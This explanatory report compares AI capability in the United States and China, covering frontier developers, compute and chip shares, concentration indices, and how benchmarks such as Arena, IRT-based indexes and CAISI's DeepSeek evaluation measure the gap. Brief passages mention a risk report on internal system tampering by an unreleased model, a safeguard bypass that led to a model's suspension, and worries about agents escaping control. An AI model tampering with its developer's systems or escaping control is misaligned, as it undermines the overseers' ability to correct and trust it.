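# AI capability in the United States and China, and whether a leap in AI agents would shift strategic advantage

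## Who is competing, and what would count as a leapfrog?

Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from companies in the United States or China. American companies have led since 2023. Chinese companies have stayed close behind with less computing power, and several of their releases since the start of 2025 have surprised foreign observers. The size of the gap, and whether it is shrinking, matters to both governments because AI systems have begun to carry out work in addition to answering questions. The industry calls these systems agents. A country that got well ahead in agents might gain an advantage in industry, cyber operations or war, but its rival might also catch up within months or put weaker systems to better use.

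### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date. A model can lose that status within months as better ones are released. Specialized systems, such as video generators and chess programs, do not qualify, however good they are.

Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Developers can track progress internally by measuring a model's error in predicting text, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage at all. Much of agents' skill comes from that stage. Outsiders therefore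 rank models mostly by testing them, and the ranking depends partly on which tests they choose.

AI models need computing power, or compute, both to be trained (training compute) and to run for users (inference compute). An agent working for an afternoon may call its model hundreds of times where a chatbot would call it once, so a country's stock of inference compute limits how many agents it can keep running.

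Training produces a model's parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface, as American companies do with Claude and GPT. If it publishes them instead, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Hardly any famous "open" model meets that standard. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Still, a developer cannot take back published weights, and an American start-up or a foreign army can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines without asking anyone.

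### The developers, and who leads

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier in the United States as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes GPT and ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

Four Chinese developers come up most often in comparisons with them. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund and became famous abroad almost overnight in early 2025. Moonshot AI is a start-up that makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. All four have published weights for important models, which is why many people treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as near synonyms,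 although OpenAI also published an open-weight model in August 2025 and Amazon did so in December 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December 2026, according to scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis cited in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models. Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields.

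The strongest models have not been released. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased system called Model 2. It surpassed the company's Claude Mythos 5, and staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). By late November, unreleased models had become a subject of argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described these models as far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. One such model, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been unsolved for more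 than 150 years.

Outsiders have no good way to measure this private frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese developers may also be holding models back. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier in private. This could be true in either country.

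### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question by running a model once. An AI agent runs the model in a loop with tools, acting on the results over many steps to pursue a goal with little supervision. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), legal definitions have largely missed this change.

When a shop's invoicing program gets the tax wrong on some orders, a programmer can paste the faulty code into a chatbot and get a corrected version back, but she still has to install it, test it and go back to the chatbot if it fails. With an agent, she instead gives the goal, which is to fix the tax error without breaking anything else. The model first plans to reproduce the error, find the rounding code, change it and run the program's tests. It then outputs a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests an action, in this case running the tests. Ordinary software around the model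 runs them and reports that one of the 200 fails. The model requests the file with the rounding code, outputs an edit and requests the tests again. The invoice test now passes, but a refund test fails because refunds go through the same code with negative amounts. The software feeds the error message back to the model, which revises its edit and requests the tests again. All 200 pass, and the agent stops with a short report.

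The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, a memory of earlier steps and the loop, and it can set limits, such as which files the model may change. A better scaffold can make the same model a better agent. Different companies can make the scaffold and the model. Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, reportedly built its Youtu-Agent framework on a DeepSeek model.

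Checking and retrying matter because even a low error rate adds up over many steps. An agent that got each step right 99 percent of the time and could not notice its own mistakes would finish a 100-step job only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, it would finish about 90 percent of the time. This arithmetic is rough because real agents catch some of their errors, but a small difference between two models can become a large difference between the agents that run on them.

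AI systems can be agentic to different degrees. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, Rickli and Knappe (2026) measure this by four criteria: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the goal, the ability to adapt, and independence in carrying out the task. They distinguish agency from mere autonomy because a system can be independent but score close to zero on the other three criteria, as a thermostat does.

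### "Agentic AI" in American and Chinese usage

Beyond that core, people in both countries use the term "agent" loosely. *Lost in Definition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares leading firms' published definitions by seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy was the only feature that all the firms required, and they disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey told its readers that anyone who had asked a model for a sonnet had already used a rudimentary agent. CSIS would prefer the US government to ask where a system fits into an organisation's work, what it may start without approval, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

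Chinese has several common terms for what English calls an AI "agent". DigiChina's *How China talks about ‘agentic AI’* (2025), a lexicon from a Stanford University project, sorts them into two families. One uses *dàilǐ* (代理), a representative or proxy, and suggests a system that acts on someone's behalf. The other stresses independence, and its most common word is *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), an "intelligent entity". A Chinese government think tank used both in a single 2024 report, sometimes adding the English word "agent" for clarity. DigiChina concluded that the definition was still taking shape.

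An official definition followed in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes agents in English as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The Chinese title uses *zhìnéngtǐ*, the entity word. The range of products is wide. In a published interview, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) cited phone assistants, "stewards" that run on a user's own device, and agents in the cloud. Some phone assistants would probably fail the test that IBM and OpenAI apply.

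The contrast between American and Chinese views of agents is easy to overstate. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a commentary with a full translation of the guidelines, says many American experts worry about agents escaping control, while many Chinese experts trust spending limits, access permissions and off-switches to contain them. That may be a fair impression of the mood, but the commentary names no experts on either side. The guidelines themselves distinguish decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone, which is close to what CSIS wants from Washington. A firmer difference is who defines agents. In the United States it is mostly companies with products to sell, while in China the state has listed 19 kinds of use, from scientific research to social governance, in which it wants agents at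 work.

CSIS cites a survey in which 35 percent of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use agentic AI. If that figure includes chatbots that only write text, it is weak evidence of how many organisations use agents in the stricter sense. Chinese and American adoption figures may also be based on different definitions of an agent, which would make them hard to compare.

### Catching up, overtaking and pulling away

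A follower narrows the gap when it gets closer to the leader but is still behind. It overtakes when its best model becomes better than the leader's best, and only this counts as a leapfrog. The leader pulls away when it improves faster than the follower. News coverage tends to confuse these. An Associated Press headline in September 2026 included the words "China closes the technology gap with the US", but Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, describe narrowing, with the United States still ahead in model capability and China catching up fast.

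On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, and the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed. On 9 November Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, and the gap widened again. Because progress comes in jumps like these, the result of a comparison can depend on its date. A Chinese model that led for only five days, until the next American release, would barely count as a leapfrog.

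Gul doubts that overall rankings are the right place to look for a leapfrog. He suggests that perhaps no single Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies may each take the lead in a different area, as he thinks ByteDance, best known for TikTok, has done in video generation. This applies to some extent to agents, since a Chinese developer might pull ahead on long practical tasks, through a better scaffold or more reinforcement learning, while its model still trailed on exam questions. That would be a leapfrog in agents, arguably the kind that matters most, whereas a series of Chinese firsts in video, speech or price would not.

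Secrecy also complicates the test. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If they did, a Chinese model could top every public ranking even though no American laboratory had fallen behind. It is safest to compare released models and treat the capabilities of private ones as unknown.

A lead in capability is also different from a lead in use. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household devices, launched its MiMo models in 2025. Gul recounts that within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many companies' models. They did not have to be the best in the world to reach that share. OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the market, since they exclude customers who buy directly from a developer. In August, by contrast, Anthropic's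 Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, but its users were all inside one company.

Strategic advantage, meaning a lasting improvement in one state's economic, military or political position relative to a rival's, is harder to gain than a lead in AI agents. Suppose an American agent doubles what a programmer can produce. If Chinese firms have an equally good agent by the time American firms have reorganised around theirs, both countries are richer but neither has gained on the other. Companies own the leading models, so a government has to obtain them and fit them into its ministries and armed forces before the state can benefit from them. A country with the second-best agents could gain the advantage if it put them to work in its ports, factories and power grids while the leader's best system was still used only in the laboratory that built it.

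## How concentrated is AI capability in the United States and China?

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few sellers dominate a market. They square each seller's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), two equal sellers score 5,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is the score for about five and a half equal sellers.

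Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same index to the nationality of frontier-model developers, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. The index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 by 2026, equivalent to a drop from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. Development is far less concentrated among companies, for which the index was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares.

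In 2025, the last complete year, 79 of the 164 models were Chinese and 68 were American. Squaring China's share of 48.2 percent adds about 2,320 to the index, and squaring the American share of 41.5 percent adds about 1,720, for a total of about 4,040. The other 17 models would add only about 107 if they all came from one country, and about 6 if each came from a different one.

The jump from there to 5,539 deserves little weight. The 2026 figure is based on 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. With so few models, a single one can move the index by hundreds of points. For example, a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The rise between 2023 and 2025 is more reliable because each of those years had more than 100 models.

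A count also treats strong and weak models alike. A list of 164 "frontier" models in one year must include many that were far from the best, and a stricter list can reverse the two countries' ranking. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that the latest AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, lists 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts 40 notable American models, 15 Chinese and three European for 2024. Segal's counts alone would give a concentration index of about 5,450, close to the figure from Akimitsu's longer list two years later.

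One way to address this problem is to weight each model by its training compute. Dror Poleg did this with Epoch AI's data and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total. Training compute is only a rough guide to quality, since Chinese developers build good models with less of it, but the result makes it unlikely that the 17 models include those of a third country with strong AI capability.

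### Chips and data centres

In the most widely quoted estimate of national compute, from May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the dataset behind this estimate covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, although the researchers thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems.

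Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records of chip shipments and on domestic production. By this estimate, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The earlier estimate for China was 15 percent, but the methods differ, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that China's share fell.

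Smuggling makes China's total compute harder to estimate. Researchers usually express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, which would be roughly 12 percent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index, reports for the world. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by the power it draws and arrives at 11 percent. Most of these numbers rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

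Squaring 72 and 10 and adding the results gives an index of about 5,300 for compute, close to the 2026 figure for models. But the two countries released similar numbers of models in 2025, whereas most of the compute is in one of them. Either situation can produce an index around 5,000, so the index is a poor guide to which country is ahead.

American companies also own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, though some of their chips are in other countries. Chinese developers rent computing power from foreign cloud providers, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, so they can use somewhat more than they own.

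The gap is wider still between the largest single sites. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They identified the buildings' cooling units in satellite images, then calculated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably installed.

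SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of the Horinger data centre in China. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it appears to be one of the largest in those hubs.

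Chips account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Horinger has about 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is 18 percent of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts, but it supports only 7 percent as much computing. Huawei's 910C chip does about three-quarters as much computing as Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as the H100.

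Colossus 2 is the largest site by computing capacity, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first by power, at about 1,037 megawatts. The five largest sites by planned capacity are also all American. The list is incomplete, but Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold outside the United States to keep it balanced. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. By then the record for computing capacity at a single site will be far higher if it keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI finds it has since August 2024.

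A huge site is most useful for training one large model. A company can spread the work of running agents for customers over many smaller sites, so China's national total is a better guide to its capacity for that work than Horinger is.

### Money and researchers

Private investment is even more lopsided. Rogelberg cites AI Index figures for 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This exaggerates the difference in resources because it misses much of the Chinese state's contribution. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that "state policy and capital" back Chinese developers' open-weight strategy. The committee was arguing for American countermeasures and had reason to stress the state's role. Still, if a local government gives a start-up cheap electricity or free use of a public computer, that support adds to the start-up's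 resources without appearing in the investment figure.

The figure also leaves out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to the think tank Brookings. That averages nearly $18 billion a year, more than all of China's recorded private AI investment in 2025. Including corporate spending still does not bring China much closer to the United States, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. State money is the only omission that could narrow the ratio substantially, but it is hard to add up. It is small on the American side, where Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

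Chinese developers also have less income to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China does much better on talent. It trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, while the United States attracts the most talented ones from around the world. The American position therefore depends on migration, but the AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the past year. More still arrive than leave, and the country has by far the most AI researchers and developers. A fall in arrivals would take years to shrink that workforce much.

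DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can recruit mostly at home. Nearly all the researchers behind its five foundational papers had studied or trained in China, according to a Hoover Institution study that Rogelberg cites. About a quarter had also been at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

### A few American leaders and a crowded Chinese field

The United States has most of the compute, and three companies there do most of the frontier work. In China, the ability to build competitive models is spread across many more companies. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with their own models, including Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and MiniMax. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained without Nvidia chips. By the end of that month, LongCat was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter.

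Gul sees this as a strength in some ways. One or two Chinese companies could fail badly and the country would still be able to compete, and foreign observers have trouble guessing where the next good model will come from. Having many developers also helps explain why China released more models than the United States in 2025 with a fraction of the compute, since each company that builds its own model family adds to the count.

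However, spreading compute across many developers leaves each with less. If twenty Chinese developers shared 2 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have 100,000, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. The real division is surely less equal, with Alibaba and other large companies holding more and start-ups less. Even so, having many companies train similar models separately is a poor use of compute for a country with only a tenth of the world's supply. A few mergers, or a government decision to favour one or two developers, could give China a stronger leading developer without any more chips.

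### What other countries hold

Other countries have people who understand AI but lack compute and the money to buy it. According to the AI Index, Chinese publications received 20.6 percent of citations in the field in 2024 and American publications 12.6 percent, so two-thirds went to the rest of the world. But the European Union has less than 5 percent of frontier AI compute, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws partly on Epoch AI. Germany, France and Japan were once leaders in scientific supercomputing but have only a marginal share of AI clusters.

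A few countries have near-monopolies further up the supply chain. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chip production at 92 percent. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These inputs could give those who control them great leverage, because a missing machine or memory chip can halt production no matter how much the buyer is willing to pay.

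That leverage mostly lets the Netherlands and South Korea stop others, and it does not give either country a frontier model. But it means that American leadership depends partly on other countries. Rhodium Group argues that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across AI technologies, from raw materials to finished devices, while the United States relies on suppliers in Asia and Europe. China is still far from self-sufficient, and Epoch AI estimates that it is currently 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

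Japan makes equipment and components that the United States needs, and Rhodium Group lists it among the partners that could fill American gaps in power equipment, raw materials and device manufacturing. The Gulf states have energy and capital, though Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investments and data centre construction. India has many software engineers and a huge number of potential users, but no developer close to the frontier.

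Segal doubts that any of these "middle powers" can make the AI world multipolar. If frontier models keep needing vast amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI speeds up the development of better AI, he expects countries that are already behind to fall further behind. The cost of entry supports his view, since Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has only 7 percent of the largest site's capacity.

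Europe 2031 projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 percent of the world's compute, Europe about 5 percent, and all other countries outside the United States about 11 percent. That would leave the United States with just under 70 percent, close to its share today. No third country comes close to the United States or China in this projection. The Chinese figure is an assumption, and a five-year forecast in this industry could easily be wrong.

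Political shocks could give other governments a stronger reason to seek alternatives to American AI. In 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards and export controls became an issue. Rhodium Group reports that the suspension angered governments and companies that had already begun to worry about relying on a service another country could switch off. They could pool their money to build a rival, but that would be slow and expensive. Running an open-weight model on their own computers is far cheaper and possible now, and the best of those models are Chinese.

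## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured?

A government choosing between an American subscription and a cheaper Chinese open-weight model would want to know how much capability it would give up with the Chinese model. Estimates available in the spring of 2026 put the gap at 2.7 percent, two months or eight months. They differ mostly because they come from different kinds of test.

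### Votes between pairs of answers

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where anyone can compare models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. Leaving ties aside, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their comparisons:

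1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no difference the share is one half. With a difference of 400 points it is ten elevenths, or about 91 percent.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used these ratings to compare the two countries. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the American models with 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview led the Chinese models with 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives the reported gap of 2.7 percent, which Stanford HAI describes as "effectively closed". By the formula, a 39-point lead means the American model wins about 56 percent of the comparisons.

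The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American model would still win 56 percent of the time, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4 percent. Celsius temperatures have the same problem, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Stanford HAI reports the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, apparently because the divisor changed.

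The win rate is more useful. It shows that voters had trouble telling the two countries' best models apart. But the American lead on Arena was larger than it had been a year earlier. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model, which corresponds to a 50.7 percent win rate for the American model.

Votes also measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct. Stanford HAI used a version of the ratings that adjusts for style, but it also cites Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers could improve their standing by trying out several variants of a model and by training on Arena-style data. A more serious limitation is that most visitors can't check a long proof or a day's worth of programming. If both models answer an everyday request well, the vote is close to random, even if one of them is far better at harder work. A 56 percent win rate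 in chat is therefore weak evidence that the two models are nearly equal as agents.

### Indexes with chosen weights

Tests with right answers don't depend on taste. Scores from several tests are usually combined in a weighted average, and the weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 on agent tasks, while model B scores 80 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. If mathematics counts for 70 percent, A leads by 78 to 75.5.

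Weighting benchmarks equally is also a choice. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* sets each era's best result on a benchmark to 100, scores the other models relative to it, and averages four benchmarks with equal weight. By that method, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, nearly matching GPT-4o's 95.5. Replacing one of the four benchmarks with a second coding test would have given coding more influence, even with equal weights.

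People in this debate most often quote Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the index's weight. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, reached a score on this index that American models had reached only 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. The blogger put the same model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an index from Epoch AI that doesn't use hand-picked weights. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on Epoch AI's.

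Neither result is wrong. A software company looking for a coding agent might prefer an index that emphasises agents and code, and scaling01 accepts that Artificial Analysis's rankings fit users' experience well. Such an index is less suitable for measuring general capability.

Developers can also aim for high scores on a popular index. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese laboratories can keep up on any test for which someone can build a similar training environment. Z.ai has a particular reason to try because it is publicly traded and, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, scores on such indexes directly affect its share price. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to that. Scores can overstate the abilities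 of American models too. Lambert gives Google's Gemini 3 as an example of a model with superb scores but little use as an agent.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

If two students sit different exams and score 60 and 70 percent, nobody can say who is better without knowing which exam was harder. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from a table of results. Applied to AI models, its simplest version is:

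p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 88 percent of the time when its ability is 2 units higher, and 12 percent of the time when it is 2 units lower. A computer starts with guesses for every θ and δ and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the actual results as closely as possible.

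Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. Arena uses the same curve on a different scale, with an opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works with a model's total score on each benchmark, where the basic method uses single questions:

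score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent. The slope α (alpha) sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but models tested on several of the same benchmarks provide a link between the others, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

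Like Arena's ratings, this scale has no natural zero. The predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. The published index fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the ECI uses each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings, so it reflects what a model can do at its best more than what a typical user gets.

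IRT removes the need to choose weights by hand, but someone still has to choose the tests. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is not strictly true. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. This assumption could also hide a difference between the countries, because a Chinese model that was excellent at mathematics and poor at long agent tasks could have the same ECI score as an American model with the opposite strengths.

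### From scores to months

To convert scores into time, researchers plot the capability of each country's best models against their release dates, with one line per country. There are two ways to measure the distance between the lines.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. On the chart, it is the horizontal distance from the follower's newest model back to the leader's line. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, released on 16 April, had scored 144.9, so the lag was about seven and a half months. Measuring instead from the nearest American model below DeepSeek's score, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0, released in March), gives a lag of about eight months. The margin of error matters more than this choice, because the confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2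 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range that American models had taken months to cross.

The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. On the chart, it is the horizontal distance from the leader's newest model to the point where the follower's line reaches the same height. This lag is a forecast because the follower's line stops at today's date and has to be extended to reach that point.

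The backward-looking and forward-looking lags differ whenever the countries improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need nearly ten months to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's estimates from July 2026 show this pattern. Straight lines fitted to the ECI scores gave a backward-looking lag of about six months. But the Chinese line would not reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months.

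That forecast ranged from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027, and even the earliest date may have been too late. If Raschka is right that Kimi K3.1 Pro is on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, a Chinese model had probably reached Mythos Preview's level by early November. He used a different index, though, so the comparison is rough.

Fitted lines smooth out the jumps between releases, but they can hide a real change of pace. Lags between individual models keep those jumps, so they depend on when they are measured. A country's backward-looking lag is shortest on the day it releases a new best model, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a smaller average gap than measuring on the first of every month.

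### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest open-weight model. On 1 May it published its estimate that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, draws on 285 hacking puzzles in which the model breaks into a system or examines files to find a secret string. In SWE-Bench Verified, models repair real faults in open-source software, and in PortBench, they rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The two science tests contain olympiad problems and graduate-level questions, and the three mathematics tests come from advanced high-school competitions. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles.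 CAISI keeps PortBench secret and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. Such benchmarks are called held-out, and their questions are kept private so that developers can't train models on them.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32%* | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
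| Software | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| | IRT rating | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

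\* CAISI's estimate from part of the benchmark.

CAISI fitted the simple formula p = σ(θ − δ) to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older benchmarks not used to test V4. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It then scaled the scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, which means its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1 and it should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. On one that V4 solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99 percent of the time, so the same lead makes a much smaller difference.

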